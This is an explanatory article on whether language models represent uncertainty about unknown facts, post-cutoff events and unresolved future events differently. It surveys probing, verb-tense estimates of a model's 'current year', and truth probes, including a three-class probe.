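# Do language models represent uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about facts?

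## Unknown facts, unresolved events and the knowledge cutoff

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The model's answers from memory draw on that text. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model can therefore lack an answer because it never learned the fact, because the event came after the cutoff, or because the event has not happened yet. Researchers have good ways to measure how unsure a model is, but whether its internal states also reflect the reason is a separate question. The distinction matters in practice because a user should search an archive for a fact the model never learned, but wait for an event that has not happened yet.

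Take a model whose training text ends in June 2024. In December 2026 someone asks it, without web search, how likely each of these claims is to be true:

| Claim | Who can know the answer in December 2026 | What would move a 50% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A certain Nebraska village had more than 300 inhabitants in the 1950 census | Anyone who opens the census volume | The census volume, or any text that quotes it |
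| The candidate whom the Law and Justice party backed won Poland's 2025 presidential election | Anyone who followed the news | Any report from after the vote |
| The Republican candidate will win the 2028 US presidential election | Nobody | Nominations, polls and finally the vote |
| The next roll of a fair die will come up even | Nobody | Nothing, until the die lands |

The model could defensibly answer 50% to all four questions. The village's population is an unknown fact, one that was settled before the cutoff but that the model did not learn or cannot recall. The Polish result is a post-cutoff event, settled too late to be in the training data. The 2028 American election is an unresolved event, since its outcome is not yet settled when the question is asked. The die roll is also unresolved, but no expertise can improve on 50% for a fair die, whereas a good political analyst might improve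 on 50% for the election and should do better still by October 2028.

### Missing knowledge and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and remains even when everything knowable is known. The village is clearly an epistemic case, and the die is clearly an aleatoric one. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, a roll of the dice. The standard survey of the distinction in machine learning is Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019).

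A forecaster with this evening's pressure readings will predict tomorrow's temperature better than one who has only the monthly average. Much of the uncertainty about tomorrow is therefore missing knowledge, though not the kind that a training set holds. So it seems too simple to match epistemic uncertainty with the past and aleatoric uncertainty with the future. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) comes close to doing this. Its epistemic example is the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which is 5 but which GPT-4o mini gave as 6. Its aleatoric example is tomorrow's temperature, on the ground that no amount of training data settles it.

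Clearer counterexamples include future events that are already known and past facts that can't be recovered. Long before June 2024, astronomers had published the time of the total solar eclipse over Sydney on 22 July 2028 to the minute, so a model can recall it like any other fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives the example of whether a mosquito annoyed Caesar while he crossed the Rubicon, which has a definite answer, but the evidence is permanently lost. A die that has already landed under a cup is an intermediate case, because the right estimate for "even" is still 50%, but lifting the cup would now settle it.

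*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, so even this standard example of chance can count as missing knowledge, depending on the model of analysis. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) generalizes this into the rule that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. By this rule, more text from before June 2024 would make only the village question easier. A search engine in December 2026 would also help with the Polish election, and two more years of news would help with the American one as well.

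Real questions also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. The psychologists Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, argue that one judgment can involve both to different degrees. This fits the 2028 election, because the model lacks two years of political news, and the outcome would still depend partly on chance if it had that news. Some critics, including Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) in *Position*, find the pair of terms too limited for chatbots, but it is adequate for stating the problem.

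### What the cutoff adds

The Polish election took place after the model's training data ends. Text from before June 2024 contains speculation about it but no result, much as it does for the American election of 2028. To tell that the Polish election has been decided and the American one has not, the model needs some indication that it is running in December 2026, which the training data cannot supply.

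This case also strains the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why with a small construction. A hidden fact J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data comes entirely from one region, where every label is a coin flip that has nothing to do with J. The question concerns another region, where the label Y equals J. The standard accounting splits the total uncertainty about Y, given training data D, into two parts:

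H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and each term is an average over possible datasets. H(Y | J, D) is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew J. The mutual information I(J; Y | D) is the epistemic part, the uncertainty that learning J would remove. In Young's construction, the total is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, however much training data arrives. But one observation from the other region brings the epistemic part to zero.

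The field defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data removes and measures it by mutual information, but in this example the definition and the measure therefore conflict. Young proposes three classes instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere reduces. In a noisy version of the example, where labels in the other region match J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is about 0.53 bits and the aleatoric part 0.47. Training data still never lowers the epistemic part, while ten observations from the other region bring it below 0.01 bits.

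The Polish election falls into Young's third class if the training region is text from before June 2024 and the other region is text from after the vote. The fit is not exact, because older text contains hints about a coming election, such as which parties were popular, whereas Young's training data contains none. But once a model has extracted those hints, more text from the same period cannot help it learn who won. Comparing several models with the same cutoff may not reveal this gap in their knowledge either. Young proves that when training drives every network to the same optimal prediction, their disagreement falls to zero while the epistemic uncertainty remains.

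Knowledge cutoffs are also less sharp than a single date would be, and a developer's stated cutoff can differ from the date where the model's knowledge actually ends. Young covers a version of this in which a small share of the training data comes from the informative region. With the 90% labels, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains as long as the expected number of such examples is below about 0.8. This bound is for an ideal learner, and a real network may well need many more mentions of an event before it can recall the result.

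A much older argument distinguishes the two elections by whether claims about them are already true or false, rather than by what anyone knows. Aristotle, in *De Interpretatione 9*, considered the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If it is already true, he reasoned, it was true ten thousand years ago, the battle cannot fail to happen, and there is no point in deliberating about it. He found this absurd. On a common reading, he concluded that the statement is not yet true or false, although "there will be a battle or there will not" is true. A statement about yesterday's battle is true or false even if nobody knows which. In 1920 the logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave statements about an open future a third truth value, written ½, as Simons (2014) recounts in *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility*. Under his rules "battle or no battle" also has the value ½, so the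 value is not a probability, which would be 1 for that statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* traces a rival view to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. On this view, a claim about the future is true now if the event will in fact occur, even though it could still fail to occur. Ju and Grilletti (2018), in *A Dynamic Solution to the Puzzle of Sea Battle*, list six earlier solutions before adding their own. Researchers can study language models without settling the dispute, but anyone who trains a classifier to detect truth takes a side in it when choosing a label for a claim about the 2028 election.

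### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, this list has 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates a property from a weighted sum of the entries. For example, if the hidden state had only two entries, 2 and 1, and the probe had learned the weights 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The standard logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's output rises or falls as the hidden state moves along it.

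Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, show for image models that a probe reading of 0.5 can mean either that the label is fuzzy, as when only about 60% of people call an olive a fruit, or that the probe was trained on too few examples. An ordinary linear probe returns the same number in both cases, so they fit a distribution of classifiers instead of one. Classifiers that all give values near 0.5 indicate a fuzzy label, while a split between values near 0 and values near 1 indicates too few examples. This shortage is in the probe's training data and is easy to confuse with a gap in the model's own knowledge.

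The model's output offers a cruder measure. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and token entropy summarises how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A yes-or-no answer at 50/50 has an entropy of 1 bit, one at 90/10 has 0.47 bits, and six equally likely die faces have about 2.6 bits. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the limits of entropy with the Swedish lake Vänern. High entropy after "Vänern is the largest lake in" suggests that the model doesn't know the answer, while high entropy after "Vänern is" mostly reflects how many ways the sentence could continue.

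Entropy can also differ from stated confidence, the probability or certainty that a model expresses in words. Suppose a model has to state the percent chance that a fair die comes up even, and it puts 99% of its probability on writing "50" and the rest on one other number. The entropy of that choice is only about 0.08 bits, even though an answer of 50% expresses complete uncertainty about whether the roll will be even.

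Three scores recur in the studies of probes and forecasts.

- AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and two negative cases score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive case wins in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Expected calibration error measures calibration, the agreement between confidence and frequency. Researchers group claims by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share that came true in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. If 6 of 10 claims at 70% come true and 7 of 10 claims at 90% do, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20 and the error is 0.15.
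- The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better.

These scores can't show why a model was unsure. If a model answers 50% for each of a thousand claims, and 500 of them are true, its calibration error is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.25, whether the claims are about Nebraska villages or dice. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, which is the reason for looking at the model's hidden states.

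### Four tests of "represents differently"

A model might have a single "unsure" signal that is equally active for the village, both elections and the die. Showing that it has more than this one signal requires four results, and no published study appears to have obtained all four for unknown facts, post-cutoff events and unresolved events together.

1. Readability: a probe can read the difference from hidden states.
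2. Specificity: what the probe reads is not just confidence, date words or topic.
3. Transfer: the result carries over to new topics and to models with other cutoffs.
4. Use: the model relies on the difference when it answers.

Readability is the easiest property to show but provides the weakest evidence. A researcher collects a few thousand claims, half about unknown facts and half about post-cutoff events, trains a probe on some of them and measures its AUROC on the rest. However, hidden states preserve much of a claim's wording, so a probe can separate almost any two sets of claims that differ in vocabulary.

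This is why specificity matters so much. In the four claims above, a rule that looks for a year after 2024 would pick out the two elections without using a model. A better set of questions would combine the properties in different ways. The Sydney eclipse, the American election and a die landing on an even number on election day all belong to 2028, and the election and the die could both have a confidence of 50%. An unrecorded die roll from 1950 would be the past counterpart. Ahdritz and colleagues studied missing knowledge versus chance in running text, not dates, but their controls would be useful here. They trained separate probes within narrow bands of the model's own entropy, for instance only on tokens between 2 and 3 bits, so that a probe could gain little by reading off confidence. They also balanced the token just before the target, and compared their probes with one given only the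 model's initial encoding of that token.

To transfer across topics, a probe trained on elections should work on sports results or company mergers without retraining. Transfer across models is a more demanding and more informative test. A probe usually cannot be moved from one model to another because the numbers in their hidden states mean different things, so the researcher repeats the procedure on each model and checks where the boundary falls. An event of September 2024 is post-cutoff for a model with a June 2024 cutoff, but it is an ordinary fact that a model with a June 2025 cutoff may have learned. The question's wording and date are the same for both models, so if the probe's reading changes with the cutoff, date words cannot explain the change.

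A linear probe shows only that information is present in the hidden state, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. A researcher can shift the hidden state along the probe's direction, or remove that component, while the model generates its answer. If the direction separates post-cutoff from unresolved events and the model relies on it, pushing the Polish question towards "unresolved" should change the reply from something like "this was after my training data, so check the news" to "this has not been decided yet". A push of the same size in a random direction should not have that effect, and if it does, the experiment shows only that disturbing the model changes its reply.

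## How models represent the current date and the line between past and future

The Polish election of 2025 comes before the American election of 2028 whatever today's date is, but calling one past and the other future requires knowing the current date. Philosophers call the order of events from earlier to later the B-series, and their division into past, present and future the A-series. *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference* (Zhang and Rayz, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. If a model with a June 2024 cutoff treats the cutoff as the present, it places both elections in the future and no longer distinguishes events that happened after its cutoff from events that haven't happened yet.

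Language models carry information about the chronological order of events. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2 models as they processed the names of about 37,500 historical figures, 31,300 songs, films and books, and 28,400 newspaper headlines. On held-out items, the probes for the 70B model explained 84% of the variation in death years, 89% in release dates and 75% in publication dates. But all these dates were in the past, and a model can represent their order without representing where the present falls.

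### A current year read from verb tense

The best evidence on where models place the present comes from verb tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's implicit current year by giving it the prompt "In [year] there" and measuring the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there" a model should favour "was", and after "In 2040 there" it should favour "will". They added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as past, and those of "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. English does not separate the present from the future cleanly, since "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". These five words accounted for more than 90% of the next-token probability on average, so ignoring other words lost little.

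The tense-based current year is the first year for which present and future verbs together outweigh past verbs. For example, if past verbs lead for every year up to 2022, with 60% against 35% for 2022 itself, but trail by 30% to 65% for 2023, the tense-based current year is 2023.

Across 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, that year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated versions of the same text, was off by 2.71 years. Four models matched their cutoff year exactly, eight were early and one was late. The boundary moved with the cutoff even though the prompt was identical. The five models with a September 2020 cutoff gave 2019 or 2020, while the five with a December 2023 cutoff gave years from 2022 to 2024. Adding the month to the prompt reduced the average error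 to 0.75 years, but it also put OLMo2-7B's present in January 2029, so the months don't seem reliable.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its open OLMo2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the boundary comes from. The models are trained in two stages on different text. From the first stage to the second, the tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. The year given by a simple count of which tenses share a sentence with which years also moved, from 2017 to 2023. The model can therefore produce this result without any notion of today, just by having learned that people write "in 2019 there were" far more often than "in 2019 there will be". This could also explain why most of the errors are early, because much of the text that mentions the last year or two of a model's training data was written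 before those years were over.

### One direction that controls tense

The same study then examined the hidden states of OLMo2-7B. The experiment runs the model on two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", and copies one component of the hidden state at the last token of the year from the 2040 run into the 1960 run, leaving the rest unchanged. If that component carries the relevant information, the model's next word should change from "was" to "will".

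The researchers used a training procedure to find the direction along which such swaps work best. They trained on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested on 1,024 other pairs. They found a single direction that shifts the tense as expected from layer 4 to layer 22. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the swap changes what the model writes. But they measured only tense, so the direction could encode a graded position in time or just a past-or-future label.

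The controls help to narrow down what the direction responds to:

- Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, which is just the share in which the tense did not need to change.
- In a copy of the model with random weights, the procedure found nothing, with 0% success in every layer.
- Swapping in values from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed, although success reached 46% in one layer.
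- Swapping in values from numbers in arithmetic, such as 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", succeeded more than 90% of the time in five early layers. Success fell to 62% at layer 18 and 15% at layer 24.

The arithmetic result is the most informative. In the early layers, the direction responds to any four-digit number that looks like a year, whether or not it refers to time. The effect on arithmetic numbers declines in later layers, and Van Adrichem and colleagues infer that the direction becomes specific to dates there. That may be right, but swaps between real years in a capitalised version of the prompt also weakened with depth, from 74% at layer 4 to 41% at layer 18, where swaps between arithmetic numbers still worked better. Some of the decline may be because the direction carries over less well to any new wording in later layers.

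### The year a model states

Before instruction training, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten prompts asking for the current year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations, the fine-tuned model answered 2223, but the year implied by its use of tense was 2022. The model appears to learn the year it states late in training, largely from the dates in its fine-tuning data.

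The two years also respond differently to a prompt. The researchers put the sentence "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message, and repeated this for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with such a date prompt stated the target year in 94.6% of cases. Its tense-based year matched in only 1.7%, and it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said. The gap varies a good deal between models:

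| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-based year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Directly editing OLMo2-1B's weights moved the year implied by its use of tense to within six years of all eight targets, but the year it stated remained 2022 or 2023. No method the researchers tried moved both years.

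A chatbot with today's date in its system prompt can therefore report correctly that it is December 2026 and still favour future verbs after "In 2025 there". For a model with a June 2024 cutoff, the tense boundary would usually put the Polish and American elections on the same side. The boundary roughly marks where the training text ends and doesn't separate settled events from unsettled ones. Qwen3.5-27B's 53.3% suggests that the separation is not inevitable, but size alone doesn't explain that result, since the figure for Gemma3-27B is 25.6%.

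Models can make better use of a supplied date when the task requires it. Zhang and Rayz gave four models an anonymised timeline and a "current time", then asked them to rate from 0 to 1 how close an event was to that time. When they moved the current time, the peak in the ratings moved with it, and the ratings declined on both sides, more steeply towards the future. Beyond 50 years, the ratings of Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini became erratic. The prompt contained both dates, so the models could answer by comparing two numbers. The experiment shows that a model can work out what is past relative to a given date, but not that it does so without being asked.

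### Events without a year in the sentence

Users often name an event without giving its year. To test this case, van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 29 prompts about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and compared past verbs with present and future ones as before. They used the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, whose training data ends in December 2023. Some of the events fall after that date, including the Milan and Cortina Games in February 2026 and the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

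All four models favoured the past tense for every event, with no clear change around the cutoff. The International Olympic Committee chose Milan and Cortina in 2019 to host the 2026 Winter Olympics, so the training text very probably contained the date. The wording may partly explain the preference for the past tense, since "During the" followed by an event often begins an account of something that is over. Even so, if the models had retrieved each event's date and compared it with their tense-based year, their preference should have shifted somewhat between the Brexit campaign and the Los Angeles Olympics. The simplest explanation is that the tense signal depends on year words and not on knowledge of whether an event has occurred.

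A second test avoided verbs and asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies a current year between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts and a real but outdated one for 81%. The same models place the present in 2023 or 2024 when tested by verb tense, but the facts they recall imply much earlier and inconsistent years.

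To decide whether a named event is past, a model has to link the event to a date and then compare that date with "now". Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) found in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that this link is unreliable. They used a dataset called TimeStress, which contains 2,003 popular facts that held for a limited period before 2021, and about 521,000 statements that combine them with right and wrong dates. A model should give "Barack Obama" a higher probability as the answer to "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than to the same question about 1998. Each fact has on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, which may be a year, a month or a full date.

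Among 18 models, the best five preferred the correct date in 78% to 87% of comparisons. But the most robust model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B, preferred it in every comparison for only 11% of facts, and most of the others did so for at most 3%. This criterion is strict, because a single error counts as failure, and a model that is imprecise about the year a presidency began will get some close comparisons wrong. Some errors are harder to explain this way. For facts where a model preferred the correct date in at least 95% of comparisons, 19% of the wrong dates it still preferred to a correct one were at least one full validity period from the middle of the true period, and 6% were at least three periods away. For Obama's eight years in office, three periods away means before 1989 or after 2037.

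These facts are all in the past and mostly well known, so models are unlikely to link upcoming events to their dates any better. A model could have a sharp boundary between past and future at 2024 and still place an event on the wrong side because it recalled the wrong year.

### Distance from a reference year

Similarity ratings give another, less direct indication of a "now". Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance: the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, the number of digits one would have to change, and a logarithmic distance centred on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the last of these is

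d(i, j) = | log |R − i| − log |R − j| |

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. With R at 2025 and natural logarithms, 2015 and 2005 are 0.69 apart, while 1825 and 1815 are only 0.05 apart. The same ten years count for about fourteen times less two centuries back. Human perception of loudness or weight shows a similar compression, known as the Weber–Fechner law.

The measure centred on 2025 fitted best in six of the 12 models. It explained 58% of the variation in Llama-3.1-70B, against 49% for plain logarithms, and 63% against 54% in Qwen2.5-14B. None of the measures fitted the two smallest Llama models. However, Li and colleagues set R to 2025 instead of estimating it from the fit. They separately looked for the stretch of years that each model tells apart most sharply, which gave estimates of 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B,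 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. A further problem with GPT-4o is that the measure centred on 2025 also fitted best when the prompt called the same values "numbers" instead of years. So the ratings suggest a region of finer distinctions in the recent past, but they locate the present much less precisely than verb tense does.

Li and colleagues also searched the ten open models for neurons that respond much more strongly to a value labelled "Year" than to the same value labelled "Number". These made up 0.67% to 1.71% of the neurons they examined. In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the reference year and rose for years further from it in either direction. In one late layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in activity for past years.

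Models rated future years as more alike than past ones, and separate models that turn text into vectors also placed future years close together. This is probably because less distinctive text exists about 2140 than about 1940. Any past/future probe could therefore be separating years by how much the model has learned about them, rather than by whether their events are settled.

Models also appear to represent the length of time ahead on a logarithmic scale. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models scenarios with horizons from one day to 500 years and measured each scenario's position along a direction taken from a probe. On average, the logarithm of the horizon explained between 91% and 95% of the variation in position, depending on the model. Prompts that name the time scale and prompts that only imply it produced different patterns in early layers, but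 the patterns became more alike in later layers. How far away an event is doesn't determine how uncertain it is, since the Sydney eclipse and the American election in 2028 are only a few months apart but the eclipse is far more predictable.

### Tense and year words as shortcuts

It is therefore easy to build a past/future probe that doesn't measure uncertainty. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, trained linear probes to classify sentences as past, present or future from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The best probes made essentially no errors. Even probes on the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined each token with its neighbours, scored above 90%. Adding a tense direction during generation produced the intended tense in 94% of open-ended sentences for Llama and 96% for Qwen, which shows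 that the models also use this information.

A probe trained on claims like "Nawrocki won the 2025 election" and "The Republican will win the 2028 election" could separate them perfectly using only "won" and "will win". Rewriting both without a verb, as "Winner of the 2025 Polish presidential election" and "Winner of the 2028 American presidential election", removes the tense but leaves the years. The years can matter a lot. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC of a related probe fell by 0.09 on average when it was limited to years after the cutoff. A stricter comparison for a model running on 5 December 2026 would use one vote from November 2026 and another due on 20 December, both described without a verb. Both events would then be in the same year and after the cutoff, but only the November vote would have a result.

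The tense direction in OLMo2-7B passes two of the four tests set out earlier, because it is readable and the swaps show that the model uses it to choose verbs. It does not pass the specificity test, because in early layers a number from a sum works as well as a year. The evidence on transfer is mixed. The boundary in the models' output moves with the cutoff across 13 models, but van Adrichem and colleagues located the internal direction in only one of them, and the tense pattern did not extend to events named without a year.

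Even a perfect date signal would capture little of a model's uncertainty. It would assign the same date to the Nebraska village's population in 1950 and the winner of that year's World Cup, although a model may know one and not the other. The swapping experiment measured only verb tense, so it is still unknown whether moving a hidden state along this direction would change the probability the model assigns to a claim.

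## Truth probes and statements that are neither known true nor known false

Truth probes are classifiers that use a model's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true or false. They come closer to measuring how likely the model considers a claim than experiments that change its next word from "was" to "will", which reveal little about this. A truth probe also returns a number for "The Republican candidate will win the 2028 US presidential election", but that number is hard to interpret because standard probes are trained only on statements whose truth is already settled.

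### From labelled statements to a score

A truth probe starts from simple statements that anyone can check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They built their probe in four steps:

1. They ran the model on each sentence and recorded the hidden state h at one layer for the last token, the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
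2. They subtracted the average hidden state μ of the training sentences.
3. They fitted weights w so that the score p = σ(w · (h − μ)) came close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, where σ is the logistic function.
4. They tested the probe on 478 sentences that they had kept out of training.

The weights w are the truth direction at that layer. A mean-difference probe is simpler and uses the direction from the average hidden state for false statements to the average for true ones.

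A probe with thousands of weights might fit a pattern that the model did not learn. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using statements about classes of animals. Four types of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy of the model with random weights. The probes' success therefore depends on what the model learned in training, but they could be detecting a learned property that correlates with truth, such as how often people write a statement.

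The early methods differ mainly in how they use labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues did without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes many pairs of a statement and its negation and looks for a direction whose scores p⁺ and p⁻ minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. For "the Republican will win in 2028" and its negation, 0.5 and 0.5 may well be the right answer, but the second term pushes the probe away from it.

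Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) used labelled statements and a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) examined both approaches and found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a linear separation between true and false statements and also looked for where the model computes it. They asked a model to label statements as TRUE or FALSE, then copied single hidden states from a run with a true statement into a run with a false one. This changed the answer when the hidden state came from the city's name, the end of the statement or the position just before the answer. The first probably holds the identity of the city and the last holds the answer itself,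 so Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the hidden states at the end of the statement represent its truth.

### Judging a statement and knowing an answer

A different type of probe estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) calls this probability P(IK), for "I know". According to Ahdritz and colleagues, Kadavath's team fine-tuned large models to predict P(IK), and the predictions tended to rise when the prompt contained relevant hints.

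A good truth probe returns a value near 0 for the statement "Paris is in Italy". P(IK) should be near 1 for the question "Which country is Paris in?" It should be low for questions about the population of the Nebraska village in 1950, the winner of the 2025 Polish election and the winner of the 2028 American election. The model doesn't know any of these three answers, and P(IK) doesn't indicate why.

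Linear probes can estimate something like P(IK) before the model generates any text. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used them to separate known from unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and subject popularity at most 0.60. These figures cover only clear cases, because the comparison excludes questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time.

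A probe meant to detect whether a model will answer correctly can also end up detecting whether a question is about events before or after the training cutoff. These two labels are almost the same if a test combines easy older questions with questions about events after the cutoff. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added 153 obscure older questions to separate the labels, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The full set also includes 143 well-known older questions and 488 about events after the cutoff.

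On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the wording of a question alone was enough to tell which side of the cutoff it was on in 94% to 95% of cases, compared with 98% for the probe. When Kazei trained probes to predict correctness, they beat the best text-based predictor by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. But on two standard sets of trivia questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the text-based predictor by 21 to 25 points.

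The refusals in this experiment are more direct evidence on whether the model treats unknown facts differently from post-cutoff events. Qwen3-1.7B got 156 of the 296 older questions wrong and refused none of them. Of the 393 later questions it failed to answer correctly, it refused 147, nearly always starting with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". So the model does behave differently in the two cases, but it may only be reacting to recent dates, because nearly all the later questions name a year and 330 of them come from files that Kazei wrote to elicit refusals.

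The date can't be the whole explanation, since the model answered most of the later questions. Among the later questions it failed, its hidden state predicted whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer 9.6 points better than the text did. Kazei then pushed the hidden state towards refusal on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. The strongest push made every reply open like a refusal, but only 30% ended up as refusals. The direction seems to control how the reply begins more than whether the model treats the answer as unavailable.

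### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A two-way truth probe places every hidden state somewhere between false and true. Suppose that hidden states have only two entries and that the probe has learned the weights 1.5 and 0, because the second entry did not vary among its training statements. The positions in this table are invented for illustration:

| Hidden state | Kind of statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
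| (2, 0) | Known to be true | 0.95 |
| (−2, 0) | Known to be false | 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | A past fact on which the model has mixed evidence | 0.50 |
| (0, 4) | A claim about 2028 | 0.50 |
| (1.5, 4) | Another claim about 2028 | 0.90 |

The probe's score does not depend on the second entry, which is where the claims about 2028 differ from the rest. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model is unsure or that the probe does not apply. The last row is more worrying because the probe gives a confident score to a hidden state unlike any it was trained on.

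Adding claims about 2028 to the training set would help only if the researcher could label them. On the common reading of Aristotle, the label is "neither". On Ockham's view, it is "true" or "false", but the researcher can't know which until November 2028.

Fiction raises the same problem, and researchers have handled it differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, because it is true within the story. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about fiction as neither true nor false. A probe's findings therefore depend partly on how researchers choose to label the statements.

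### A probe with a third class

The most thorough attempt to add a "neither" class is by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They reject three assumptions behind the usual probes:

- Truth and falsehood lie on a single axis, so that support for a statement is always 1 minus support for its negation. A model that has never encountered a city may have little support for either.
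- The labels match what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no reason to represent it as false.
- The last token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia", and the model need not carry the result forward to the full stop.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, treats a sentence as a bag of hidden states, one for each token, with one label for the whole bag. During training it selects the few tokens that best indicate the label, and only from the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". They train three of these probes, one to separate true statements from all others, one for false statements, and one for those labeled "neither". A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

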